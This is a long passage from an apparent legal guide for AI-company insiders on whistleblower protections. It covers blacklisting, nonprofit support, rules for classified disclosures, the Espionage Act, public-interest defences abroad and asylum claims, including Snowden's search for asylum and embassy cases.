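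California makes it a crime for a company to misrepresent a former employee in order to stop them from getting work, and the employee can sue for triple damages. The company may still truthfully explain why the employee left. Section 1102.5 also forbids employers from punishing an employee for whistleblowing in a previous job, though it is less clear whether this protects an applicant the company never hires.

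These laws are hard to use because a rejected applicant rarely learns what one manager told another. The risk may be greater in frontier AI, where there are few employers and many senior staff know each other. Wang says that people inside OpenAI have been hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three researchers. If those rumours reached another developer in a private conversation, they could keep her from getting a job there without leaving any evidence.

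Some people do well after a public dispute. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, and METR hired Greenblatt after OpenAI's investigators had named him as a suspected leaker. Both already had strong reputations, so their experience is weak evidence of how a junior tester unknown outside the company would fare.

### Where an insider can get help

Several nonprofits help whistleblowers who can't afford a lawyer or don't know whether they need one. They differ in what they offer:

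- Whistleblower Aid provides lawyers and represented Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal documents from Facebook in 2021.
- The Government Accountability Project has represented whistleblowers from government and private companies since 1977.
- The Signals Network can arrange legal advice, psychological support and help with the media.
- Psst lets workers store a concern in an encrypted "digital safe" and can connect people who have reported similar problems.
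- AIWI runs a service that helps AI insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information.
- Protect gives free legal advice to whistleblowers in the United Kingdom.

These groups choose which cases to take, and none can promise to replace a salary or secure a visa. An insider should check whether the person they contact is a lawyer, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't mention a charity's other staff.

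Private lawyers may take a strong case in return for a share of any compensation, especially if the statute would make the employer pay legal fees. They will be less interested if the only possible claim is that the company ignored a danger without breaking any law.

Legal advice is most useful before an internal inquiry begins. A lawyer can help the example tester word the first report so that it alleges a breach of SB 53 and make sure it goes to a protected recipient. After the company has dismissed the tester, a lawyer can still argue about what the report meant but can't change its wording.

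## Government secrets and people with security clearances

Most American civil servants have broad protection when they disclose information, but it narrows when that information is classified, or formally marked by the government as secret for national security. Someone with a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information, can lawfully take it to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside government agencies. Some may also take it to Congress. Giving it to a newspaper can lead to prison, no matter how serious a danger it reveals.

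These rules matter to AI companies because some of their staff now do military work. In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

| | Civil servants | Intelligence staff and contractors | Employees of other federal contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive unclassified information | Anyone, unless a statute specifically bars the disclosure | Supervisors, agency heads, the Director of National Intelligence, inspectors general, the congressional intelligence committees | Members of Congress, inspectors general, congressional auditors, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, responsible managers |
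| Who may receive classified information | The Special Counsel, inspectors general and sometimes Congress | The same recipients, if cleared and reached through secure channels | Only those recipients who are cleared for it, through secure channels |
| Is the press a permitted recipient? | Only for unclassified information | No | No |
| Who decides a retaliation complaint | The Merit Systems Protection Board | The agency head, after an inspector general's review | The agency head, after an inspector general's investigation |
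| Can the employee go to court? | Yes, on appeal | No | Yes, with a jury |

### Civil servants

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most current employees, former employees and job applicants at executive agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), the Act excludes the intelligence agencies, the FBI and posts that involve making or advocating policy. It would normally protect someone who tests frontier models at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

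An agency can't remove that protection with its own secrecy rules. The government dismissed Robert MacLean, an air marshal, for revealing sensitive security information after he told a reporter that it planned to take marshals off some overnight flights. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for him because a regulation, not a statute, specifically barred the disclosure. A government AI tester has less freedom to disclose a company's technical secrets, since a statute makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authority.

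Civil servants may take classified information to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects whistleblowers. They may take it to Congress only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods.

The Special Counsel also investigates retaliation and can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' employment appeals, to order a remedy. Employees can go to the board themselves if the Special Counsel closes the case or has not acted within 120 days.

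A policy disagreement alone is not a protected disclosure. A civil servant who thinks the army should never use AI has no claim, but one who reports that a particular system is likely to injure people may have one.

### Intelligence staff

The main U.S. statute for intelligence staff, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, forbids retaliation against them for reporting lawbreaking, mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It has covered contractors' employees only since 2018, five years after Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor, went to the press.

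The statute leaves enforcement to the president. According to DeVine's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2024), an agency's inspector general decides whether retaliation occurred and recommends a remedy, which the agency head may reject. The employee can then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case, but the agency can reject the panel's recommendation too.

Losing a clearance can end a career even if nobody formally dismisses the employee. The law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing, but an agency can defend its decision by showing that it would more likely than not have revoked it anyway. This standard is easier to meet than the clear and convincing evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley requires of companies, and no court reviews the result.

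### How a classified complaint reaches Congress

Intelligence staff can report an "urgent concern", which includes a serious abuse or deficiency in an intelligence activity and a false statement to Congress about one. The complaint follows these steps:

1. The employee gives it to an inspector general in a secure place or over a secure network. Under the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, a disclosure that follows the security rules counts as authorised.
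2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and, if so, to send it to the agency head.
3. The agency head has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not forward the complaint or misreports it, the employee can go directly to the committees. The employee must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and follow instructions on protecting the secrets.

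The last step can give the accused official's office control over the complaint. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. It alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, found that the first allegation did not appear credible, and she could not assess the second.

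The employee then chose to approach the committees and needed security instructions from Gabbard's office to do so. Bertrand (2026) reports in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that the inspector general's office asked for these instructions at least monthly from June. Congressional leaders first read the complaint in February 2026, as the press revealed its existence.

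Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, blamed the delay on classification problems, a government shutdown and changes of leadership. He wrote that he would probably not have considered the matter an urgent concern, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress*. CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals* notes that Fox had been an aide to Gabbard. The case is poor evidence that officials suppressed a valid warning, since Johnson also had doubts, but it shows how long the process can take.

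A Senate bill would require inspectors general to give these instructions within seven days, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The accused official's office would no longer be involved in the step that caused the delay.

### Employees of government contractors

Two contractor laws protect reports of a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger breaks no law and falls below SB 53's threshold. One covers contractors for the Pentagon and NASA, and the other, the U.S. Code's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information*, covers contractors for civilian agencies. Both also protect reports of gross mismanagement of a federal contract.

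An employee of a defence contractor has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general about retaliation. The U.S. Code normally gives the inspector general 180 days to investigate, and the agency head then has 30 days to decide whether to order reinstatement and back pay. If the agency head refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue the company.

AI companies could dispute whether this law covers them. It protects employees of companies with a "contract" or a grant, but the Pentagon announced OpenAI's 2025 award as an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement that is not an ordinary procurement contract. A court might read the statute narrowly and exclude such agreements, so staff should find out what kind of agreement their employer has signed.

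The law also excludes disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities and anything the employee discovered while working for such an agency. Those employees have to use the intelligence rules, which don't let them take their case to court.

### Changes to the watchdogs since 2025

President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the officials who sued. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) puts the number dismissed at nearly 20 and reports that the administration paused funding for the inspectors general's joint council. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) says that cancelled reports, deleted pages and mass firings have reduced oversight.

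In September 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he wanted to end anonymous complaints to the Pentagon's inspector general. Lawmakers from both parties warned that the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers (Newhouse, 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*). That prediction is hard to test because people who decide to stay silent are hard to count.

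Protection for civil servants has also weakened. Trump dismissed the Special Counsel in early 2025, and the Merit Systems Protection Board then spent several months with too few members to decide cases. In February 2026 the government finalised a rule creating a new category for posts that influence policy. It expected the category to cover about 50,000 employees. Because the Whistleblower Protection Act excludes policy posts, anyone moved into this category would have to rely on their own agency's rules against retaliation. This could include officials who set AI procurement policy.

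### The Espionage Act

A whistleblower law that protects someone's job does not by itself prevent a prosecution for leaking. Prosecutors usually charge people who give secrets to the press under section 793 of the Espionage Act, a law of 1917. If the defendant had lawful access to the information, the prosecution must prove that:

1. the defendant had a document or information relating to the national defence, which courts generally take to mean closely held information that could be damaging if disclosed;
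2. in the case of information not contained in a document or other object, the defendant had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation;
3. the defendant wilfully gave it to someone not entitled to receive it, or kept it after an authorised official demanded it back.

A similar offence covers people who had no right to possess the material, such as an employee who takes files home. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. The section doesn't mention classification, but a classified marking is strong evidence that the government closely held the information.

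The law also doesn't mention the public interest. Courts have generally understood "wilfully" to mean that the defendant knew the disclosure was unlawful, and someone who leaks a document to save lives may know that. Judges therefore tend to exclude evidence of a good motive as irrelevant to guilt. At Daniel Ellsberg's 1973 trial over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the judge would not let him tell the jury why he had copied them. The case ended without a verdict because of government misconduct.

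Defendants have also argued that the First Amendment protects leaks to the press. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *United States v. Morison* (1988), upholding the conviction of a Navy analyst who sent satellite photographs of a Soviet ship to a magazine. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution requires a public-interest defence. Julian Assange's guilty plea in 2024 did not settle how the Espionage Act applies to publishers.

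### Sentences and motives

Judges can consider motive at sentencing. The first three people in this table pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act, while Petraeus pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

| Person | What they disclosed | Reported motive | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor | One report on Russian hacking of American election systems, sent to a news site | To inform the public | 63 months (2018) |
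| Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst and contractor | At least 17 documents, many about drone strikes, given to a reporter | To expose the killing of civilians | 45 months (2021) |
| Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member | Hundreds of documents, many about the war in Ukraine, shared in online chat groups | To inform or impress friends | 15 years (2024) |
| David Petraeus, a former general and CIA director | Notebooks containing secrets, lent to his biographer | To help with the biography | Two years' probation and a $100,000 fine (2015) |

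Teixeira received a much longer sentence than Winner or Hale, but he also disclosed far more and pleaded guilty to six counts, while they each pleaded guilty to one. The difference therefore doesn't prove that the courts were more lenient with Winner and Hale because of their motives. Winner leaked a single document but received a longer sentence than Hale. The choice of charge may matter more than motive or volume, since prosecutors let Petraeus plead guilty to a misdemeanour.

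Hale's judge told him that he could have spoken out against drone strikes without taking documents. An employee of an AI company can often do the same by using unclassified evidence to describe a general danger, though a warning without proof may be easier to dismiss.

### Britain, Australia and Canada

David Shayler, a former officer of the British security service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that the Official Secrets Act 1989 gave him no public-interest defence. The judges thought this compatible with freedom of expression because he could have reported his concerns to designated officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. He received six months in prison.

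The British act is less strict with most other officials and with government contractors. Prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging, so an AI company employee working on a defence contract in London could argue that it wasn't, which Shayler couldn't do. The maximum sentence is only two years.

David McBride, an Australian military lawyer, gave journalists secret documents that they used to report alleged unlawful killings by special forces in Afghanistan. He had complained internally first, though his main concern was that commanders were investigating soldiers unfairly. He stopped trying to rely on Australia's whistleblower statute after the government moved to keep expert evidence out of court on security grounds. A judge then ruled that his duty as an officer did not allow him to disclose secrets in the public interest, and he pleaded guilty. In 2024 the court sentenced him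 to five years and eight months in prison. As in his case, a leak can serve the public in a way the leaker did not intend, which complicates any defence based on motive.

Canada has a public-interest defence in section 15 of the Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act. It applies to certain charges against people permanently bound to secrecy, such as intelligence officers. The defendant must prove that they acted to expose a crime committed in the course of government duties and that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy. The court considers how serious the crime was, how much harm the disclosure risked and whether the defendant revealed more than necessary.

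The defendant must normally have told a senior official and then an independent review body, and waited a reasonable time for each to respond. They can skip these steps if disclosure was necessary to prevent death or serious injury. No one appears to have won an acquittal under section 15, so it is unclear how generously a court would apply it.

### Should there be a public-interest defence?

The argument for such a defence can be set out in five premises:

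1. *Governments sometimes classify evidence of serious wrongdoing or danger.* American rules forbid officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, but officials decide what to classify, and the Pentagon Papers showed that secrecy can conceal years of misleading statements.
2. *The lawful channels sometimes fail.* The complaint about Gabbard took more than eight months to reach Congress, and a president can dismiss the inspectors general who receive such complaints.
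3. *When they fail, telling the public is sometimes the only way to stop the harm.* This is plausible, though a newspaper story does not always change policy.
4. *Some of these disclosures do more good than harm.* This is hard to measure, because the government usually keeps its evidence of harm secret.
5. *A court can identify those disclosures well enough to acquit the right people.* If it can't, the defence might free reckless leakers or give honest ones false hope.

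If all five are true, the law punishes some people for disclosures that left the public better off, and deters others from making them.

Security officials object that an analyst sees only part of the relevant information. A document that seems to reveal only misconduct might also identify an informant, who could be killed as a result, and a trial could not undo that. They also argue that a legal defence for leaks might encourage more people to trust their own judgement, and that proving the harm in court could expose further secrets.

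Canada's conditions partly address this objection, because someone who must try two official channels first and reveal no more than necessary is unlikely to publish hundreds of files. American courts also already have procedures for handling classified evidence. But no condition can undo the harm done by a leaker who is honestly mistaken. The strongest case is therefore for a narrow defence covering people who tried a lawful channel, disclosed little and had good evidence of a grave wrong. The harm from such a defence would depend largely on how many people misjudged whether they qualified.

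### A cleared employee and a known model failure

Suppose an AI company employee has a security clearance and supports a military unit that uses the company's model to help identify targets. (The example tester, as a foreign national, normally couldn't get a clearance.) The company's unclassified tests showed that the model often mistakes civilian lorries for military ones in dusty conditions. In a classified briefing, the employee learns that the unit is using the model in those conditions anyway.

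The contractor law would probably protect a report if the company's agreement counts as a contract. The danger is specific because the tests show when the model fails. The Pentagon could argue that the "public" the law protects doesn't include foreign civilians. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Merit Systems Protection Board has interpreted "public" to include particular groups within government, so a risk to American soldiers might qualify more easily. The employee could also allege gross mismanagement of the contract, which wouldn't depend on who was in danger.

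The safest first step is to report to the Pentagon's inspector general through a classified channel. The employee could also tell the official who oversees the contract or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, if that person has the right clearance. The employee may also tell a member of Congress, but should ask for secure arrangements before revealing anything classified. A lawyer would also need a clearance to see the classified details. If the unit belonged to an intelligence agency, the employee would have to use the intelligence channels instead.

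Telling METR or California's attorney general about the deployment could be a crime, because neither would normally be entitled to receive the information. Anthropic allows its staff to talk to METR, but a company can't authorise the disclosure of government secrets.

The employee might be able to discuss the unclassified test results outside the government, if the non-disclosure agreement allows it. But adding that a particular unit relies on the model could reveal the secret. People with clearances also often have to submit writing about their work for official review before publishing it.

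Even Canada's defence would probably not help an employee in this position who went to a newspaper. It covers only disclosures that expose a crime, and using a model despite a known failure may be reckless without being criminal. A public-interest defence designed for AI would therefore also have to cover disclosures of serious dangers where no law has been broken.

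## Asylum for whistleblowers

A state grants asylum, or permission to stay, to someone it recognises as needing protection from persecution. Asylum seldom helps whistleblowers, because a dismissal, a lawsuit or an ordinary criminal trial is usually not persecution. The best-known exception is Edward Snowden, who received temporary asylum in Russia in 2013 after asking more than 20 other countries.

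### The refugee definition

Most countries decide these claims under the 1951 Refugee Convention and its 1967 Protocol, which removed the convention's limit to events before 1951. The UN refugee agency explains the definition in UNHCR's *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* (1992), a guide for officials that courts consult but need not follow. A refugee must meet six conditions:

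1. they are outside the country of their nationality;
2. they have a well-founded fear;
3. what they fear is persecution;
4. the reason for the persecution is their race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion;
5. they are unable, or because of their fear unwilling, to rely on their own country's protection;
6. they have not done anything that excludes them, such as committing a serious non-political crime before arriving.

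UNHCR requires a refugee to be outside their country of nationality, without exception, but they need not have fled it. A student or worker who is already abroad can become a refugee because of events at home, or because they criticised their government while away. The fear of persecution must concern the country of nationality. The risk of being sued by an American company therefore doesn't give the example tester, a foreign national in California, grounds for asylum in the United States.

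A fear is well-founded if the person really has it and the facts support it. The danger doesn't have to be probable. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court suggested that a 10% chance of persecution could be enough.

Most whistleblowers' asylum claims would fail because they face prosecution rather than persecution. UNHCR describes a refugee as a victim of injustice, "not a fugitive from justice". Prosecution can amount to persecution if the punishment is excessive, if the law itself violates human rights, or if the authorities use an ordinary charge to punish someone's views. UNHCR gives the example of a "public order" charge against someone who hands out political pamphlets. Asylum officials who find it hard to judge a foreign law may compare it with their own country's law.

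Losing a job is rarely serious enough to count as persecution, although UNHCR accepts that severe limits on a person's right to earn a living can. An AI researcher whom every developer refused to hire might try this argument. They would have to show that the authorities were responsible for the blacklisting or tolerated it, and that it happened for one of the five reasons in the refugee definition.

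A whistleblower who seeks asylum will nearly always have to claim persecution for political opinion. The authorities must know of the opinion or believe that the person holds it. They must also be punishing the opinion itself, because someone who breaks an ordinary law for political reasons and faces the normal penalty is not a refugee on that ground alone. UNHCR advises officials to consider the person's motive, the act, the law used to prosecute it and the prosecutors' motives. This gives a leaker some room to argue that the punishment is for their opinion, but a government can strongly counter that claim by showing that it prosecutes all leakers alike.

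The persecutor can be a private group if the state can't or won't stop it. Applicants from democracies find it hard to show that their state would fail to protect them. In *Hinzman v. Canada* (2007), a Canadian appeals court rejected the claims of two American soldiers who had deserted over the Iraq war, because they had not tried the protections available in the United States. An AI employee who sought asylum in Canada without first complaining to an American agency or court could expect the same result.

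The exclusion for serious non-political crimes matters less. Copying files is not usually serious enough, and a leak meant to change government policy may count as a political crime. Someone who sold secrets would have a weaker defence.

Meeting the definition of a refugee doesn't guarantee asylum. The convention generally forbids states from sending a refugee back to persecution, but as UNHCR points out, neither the convention nor the protocol deals with granting asylum. States grant it under their national laws.

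### When exposing corruption is a political opinion

Dionesio Grava, a customs police officer in the Philippines, exposed smuggling that involved his superiors on three occasions. After he testified against one of them, someone slashed his tyres, poisoned his dog and monkey, and sent him a shirt with a black ribbon, which he took as a death threat. He fled to the United States, where the immigration appeals board treated the threats as personal revenge.

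In *Grava v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2000), the Ninth Circuit disagreed with the Board of Immigration Appeals. The court said that reporting a boss is not always political, but that exposing corruption "inextricably intertwined with governmental operation" is political, even if the whistleblower has no political theory. The test was whether Grava had challenged a governing institution or only a few corrupt individuals within it.

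Canada uses a broader test. In 1995, Alexander Klinko, an importer in Ukraine, and five other businessmen signed a complaint about corrupt officials. Klinko was then beaten, and his property was damaged. Canadian officials accepted that he had suffered persecution but denied that his opinion was political, because Ukraine's government also opposed corruption and had convicted 9,000 officials in a year. The Federal Court of Canada reversed that decision in *Klinko v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2000), holding that a political opinion is any opinion on a matter in which the state "may be engaged", even if the government shares it.

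American law has since become stricter. Under a 2005 statute, the protected reason must be "at least one central reason" for the harm. In *Matter of N-M-* (2011), the Board of Immigration Appeals applied this test to a Colombian woman who worked for a state medical agency. She had refused to falsify statistics or approve payment for unfinished work, and anonymous callers threatened to kill her and her son. An immigration judge granted her asylum. The board overturned the decision because the callers might only have wanted to protect a profitable scheme, and she had not shown that they cared about her beliefs.

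The Board of Immigration Appeals told judges to consider three things:

- how far the person did anything that others could see as expressing opposition to corruption, such as denouncing it at work or publishing articles;
- whether there is evidence that the persecutor was reacting to those beliefs, for instance by calling the person a subversive;
- how widespread the corruption is, and whether it reaches senior officials.

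An asylum applicant has to show that the persecutor would not have acted if not for the applicant's actual or perceived political opinion. This is a harder test than the one in American employment law, where an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The applicant's own motives can matter too. Someone who refuses to falsify accounts because they fear prison has not expressed a political opinion, though officials may still attribute one to them.

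*Ruqiang Yu v. Holder* (2012) suggests that a dispute at one workplace can be enough to support an asylum claim. Yu, a team leader at a state-run aircraft factory in Shanghai, tried to help workers whom the factory had corruptly refused to pay. The authorities jailed him when they learned that he was trying to alert officials, and the factory later fired him. The Board of Immigration Appeals called the corruption an aberration. The Second Circuit held that Yu didn't need to prove that it extended to other workplaces, and that the board should have considered whether officials had attributed a political opinion to him.

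None of these rulings gave the whistleblower asylum. The courts sent Grava's, Klinko's and Yu's cases back for new decisions. In Klinko's case, officials still had to consider whether Ukraine could protect him and whether he could live safely elsewhere in the country.

### Exposing a private company

Otgonbayar Lkhagvasuren worked for a drinks company in Mongolia. After it fired him, he joined a consumer group and publicly accused the company of selling poisonous alcohol. He said he and his family had suffered harm as a result, and that he had seen officials meeting the company's director for no good reason. In *Lkhagvasuren v. Lynch* (2016), the Ninth Circuit rejected his asylum claim because he had not proved a link between the government and the company's conduct, which the government later opposed.

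An AI employee who exposes a dangerous model is in a similar position, because the complaint concerns a company's product. The link to government would be stronger if officials had ordered the company to hide the danger or the model was part of a state programme. A belief that governments should restrict dangerous AI is much easier to call political. But the employee would have to show that someone was persecuting them for that belief, and the company would say it was enforcing a confidentiality agreement.

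Under Canada's definition of political opinion, a warning about AI safety could qualify because AI safety is a matter in which the state may be engaged. The employee would still need to show persecution and a lack of protection in their home country.

### Edward Snowden's search for asylum

Snowden flew from Hawaii to Hong Kong in May 2013 with classified files about American surveillance. Newspapers began reporting on the files on 5 June, and he identified himself four days later. American prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act. The State Department then cancelled his passport.

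Hong Kong let Snowden leave for Moscow on 23 June anyway, saying the American request for his arrest did not fully meet its legal requirements. He had a seat on a flight to Havana the next day and says he was on his way to Ecuador. An Ecuadorian consul in London had issued him a travel document, but Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, said the consul had acted without authority. Snowden didn't board the flight, and without a valid passport he was stuck in the airport's transit area for nearly six weeks.

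WikiLeaks, which was helping him, named 21 countries he had asked for asylum. It later said he had applied to six more, which it did not name. The table gives the 21 countries' public responses.

| Country | Response |
|---|---|
| Austria, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Switzerland | An applicant had to be on their territory |
| Ecuador | It could process the request only once he reached its territory |
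| Germany | He did not meet the conditions for admission |
| Italy | He had not applied in person, and the government did not consider asylum politically acceptable |
| Poland | The request did not meet the formal requirements, and the foreign minister would not have supported it anyway |
| France | It refused, citing its legal analysis and his situation |
| India | It saw no reason to agree |
| Brazil | It did not intend to reply |
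| China, Cuba | They announced no decision |
| Bolivia, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Their presidents said they were willing to take him |
| Russia | President Vladimir Putin said he could stay if he stopped harming the United States |

Snowden withdrew his first asylum request to Russia after hearing Putin's condition. The Latin American offers came in early July, but he had no safe way to travel. On 2 July, Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, was flying home from Moscow when several European countries reportedly closed their airspace to his plane because they suspected Snowden was on board. The plane landed in Vienna, and Snowden was not on it.

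Snowden applied to Russia again in mid-July 2013. On 1 August he received one year of temporary asylum, which Russian law distinguishes from refugee status. In 2014 he got a three-year residence permit, which Russia later extended to 2020. He became a permanent resident in October 2020, and Putin made him a citizen in September 2022.

The refusals of Edward Snowden's asylum requests are weak evidence of whether he was a refugee. Most of the European governments never considered that question, because he had applied from an airport in another country. If he had landed in Berlin, Germany would have had to examine his claim, though it might still have rejected it. Russia's decision to let him stay is equally weak evidence. Russia had no extradition treaty with the United States and had a political interest in sheltering him, so a whistleblower of less interest to Moscow couldn't expect the same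 treatment.

### Asylum in an embassy

Someone who can't leave the country might seek shelter in another state's embassy. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the local police may not enter an embassy without permission. But the embassy is still on the host country's territory, so a citizen of that country who shelters there isn't a refugee under the 1951 Refugee Convention, as UNHCR explains.

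The host country also doesn't have to let the person leave. Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian opposition leader whom the government accused of organising a rebellion, entered Colombia's embassy in Lima in January 1949. Colombia declared him a political refugee and asked Peru to let him leave the country safely. In the *Asylum* case (1950), the International Court of Justice held that Colombia's unilateral decision did not bind Peru, and that Peru had no duty to let him go. It reasoned that embassy asylum interferes with the host country's authority over its own territory and therefore needs a legal basis such as a treaty.

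The court ruled that the Latin American treaty Colombia relied on was not enough to justify the asylum, because it allowed asylum only in urgent cases and Haya de la Torre had gone to the embassy three months after the rebellion. In a second judgment in 1951, the court said that the asylum should end but that Colombia didn't have to hand him over. He stayed in the embassy until the two governments reached an agreement in 1954.

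Several Latin American countries have since signed a broader treaty on diplomatic asylum, but the United States has not joined it. An AI employee who entered a Latin American embassy in Washington could therefore be trapped there, and would depend on the goodwill of each new government of the country sheltering them. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, spent nearly seven years in Ecuador's London embassy before Ecuador withdrew his asylum in 2019. Police also sometimes break the rule against entering embassies. In 2024, Ecuadorian officers forced their way into Mexico's embassy in Quito and arrested Jorge Glas, a former vice-president to whom Mexico had granted asylum.

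### European calls to protect whistleblowers

In June 2015, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of legislators from the member states, asked governments to grant asylum to whistleblowers who faced retaliation at home. The request, in Resolution 2060, applied as far as each country's own law allowed and covered only whistleblowers whose disclosures met the assembly's standards. The assembly also urged the United States to let Snowden return and argue in court that his disclosures served the public.

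In October 2015, the European Parliament voted 285 to 281 to ask EU countries to drop any charges against Edward Snowden, protect him and prevent his extradition.

Neither resolution changed the law. The assembly can only make recommendations, and national authorities and courts decide asylum claims in the EU. No EU government has since granted Snowden asylum. A whistleblower could cite the resolutions as evidence that European politicians see such disclosures as legitimate, but an official would still have to apply the refugee definition. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people from retaliation at work but gives them no right to enter or stay in a country.

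### Asylum decisions in the United States in late 2026

Asylum in the United States has become much harder to get. According to NPR's *Trump effectively ended asylum* (2026), the denial rate rose from about 50% in 2024 to 94% in June 2026. The figures come from TRAC, a Syracuse University research project that tracks immigration judges' decisions. They cover all kinds of applicants, many without lawyers, so a well-documented claim may have a better chance than 6%. But weaker cases alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise in two years, and the government has dismissed many immigration judges over the same period.

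People who are not facing deportation apply for asylum to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), where an officer traditionally interviews them. The agency froze these applications in November 2025, after the shooting of two National Guard members in Washington. It later lifted the freeze for most nationalities but kept it for 39 countries under a travel ban, according to CBS News' *Trump administration scaling back asylum crackdown enacted after D.C. National Guard shooting*. China was not among those countries when President Trump expanded the ban in December 2025. In June 2026, a federal judge ordered USCIS to end its pause on immigration applications. The agency said it would comply but might appeal, according to *USCIS Confirms End of Immigration Pause* (Marquez, 2026).

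Under a rule issued in July, USCIS can skip the asylum interview and send a case straight to an immigration judge, according to Pena (2026) in *USCIS Revamps Asylum Procedures to Address Backlog*. The rule may matter more to an engineer with a complicated story, who would then have to persuade a judge while a government lawyer argued the other side.

The Supreme Court will soon consider Trump's ban on asylum claims at the Mexican border, which two lower courts have rejected. NPR reports that in December the Court will also review the policy of sending asylum seekers to other countries that have agreed to decide their claims. The border ban may not affect a whistleblower who already lives in California, but the second case could.

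### Three claims

The table shows how the refugee definition applies to three hypothetical people. The first is an American who published a developer's confidential test results and training methods, then flew to Germany. The second is an American contractor who gave a newspaper classified evidence that a military AI system was killing civilians, and also went to Germany. The third is a Chinese engineer working in California who published proof that their former laboratory in China had hidden a dangerous model failure.

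| Condition | American with company secrets | American with classified material | Chinese engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside their own country | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-founded fear | Of a lawsuit and perhaps prosecution | Of prison | Of prison, if China knows who published it |
| Persecution | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Plausibly |
| Protected reason | Weak | Arguable, but prosecutors would say they are punishing the leak | Strong if officials hid the failure, weak if only a company did |
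| No protection at home | Very hard to show | Hard to show | Easier, because the state itself is the threat |
| Not excluded | Probably | Probably | Probably, unless the US sees a security risk |

#### An American with company secrets in Germany

Americans can enter Germany without a visa for up to 90 days, so an engineer facing a trade-secrets lawsuit in the United States could apply for asylum on arrival. The claim would almost certainly fail. Germany also lets companies sue over trade secrets, so an asylum official would see nothing unusual in the American lawsuit. American courts can hear the engineer's defence, and no AI developer is publicly known to have had anyone prosecuted for leaking safety information.

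The claim would be stronger if the American government took over the dispute for political reasons. Suppose prosecutors ignored similar leaks but charged this engineer, who had criticised the president's AI policy on television. That could be evidence that the charge was a pretext. Even then, the engineer would have to explain why an American judge couldn't dismiss the charge.

A skilled engineer who wants to stay in Germany would do better to find a job there and apply for a work permit than to seek asylum. A rejected asylum claim could end in an order to leave.

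#### An American with classified material in Germany

This person has more to fear, since each Espionage Act count carries up to ten years in prison. They could argue that American law is unfair because it doesn't let a jury consider the public interest. German authorities could answer that the law applies to everyone who leaks secrets, and that Germany also punishes officials who do so.

One helpful difference in German law is that its criminal code does not count facts that violate the country's free democratic constitutional order as state secrets. If Germany judged asylum claims by that rule, an American who had revealed an unconstitutional surveillance programme would have a better argument than one who had revealed a faulty targeting system. The contractor could argue that the killings were war crimes, but would need evidence that commanders knew about the fault and kept using the system.

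André Shepherd's case suggests how a court might respond. Shepherd, an American army helicopter mechanic, deserted in Germany in 2007 because he didn't want to return to Iraq, and applied for asylum the next year. In 2015 the EU's highest court said that refugee law could protect a soldier whose service would probably involve war crimes, but that even a five-year sentence for desertion did not appear disproportionate. A Munich court rejected his claim in 2016. A leaker could face a longer sentence, which would strengthen the argument that the punishment was excessive. But a German court would also have to accept that a close ally was persecuting its citizen.

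#### A Chinese AI engineer in the United States

The engineer has the best claim of the three. A person can become a refugee because of what they publish abroad, so the engineer need not have fled China. China severely punishes the disclosure of state secrets and decides for itself what counts as a secret, so the engineer could argue that a secrecy charge would really be punishment for embarrassing the government.

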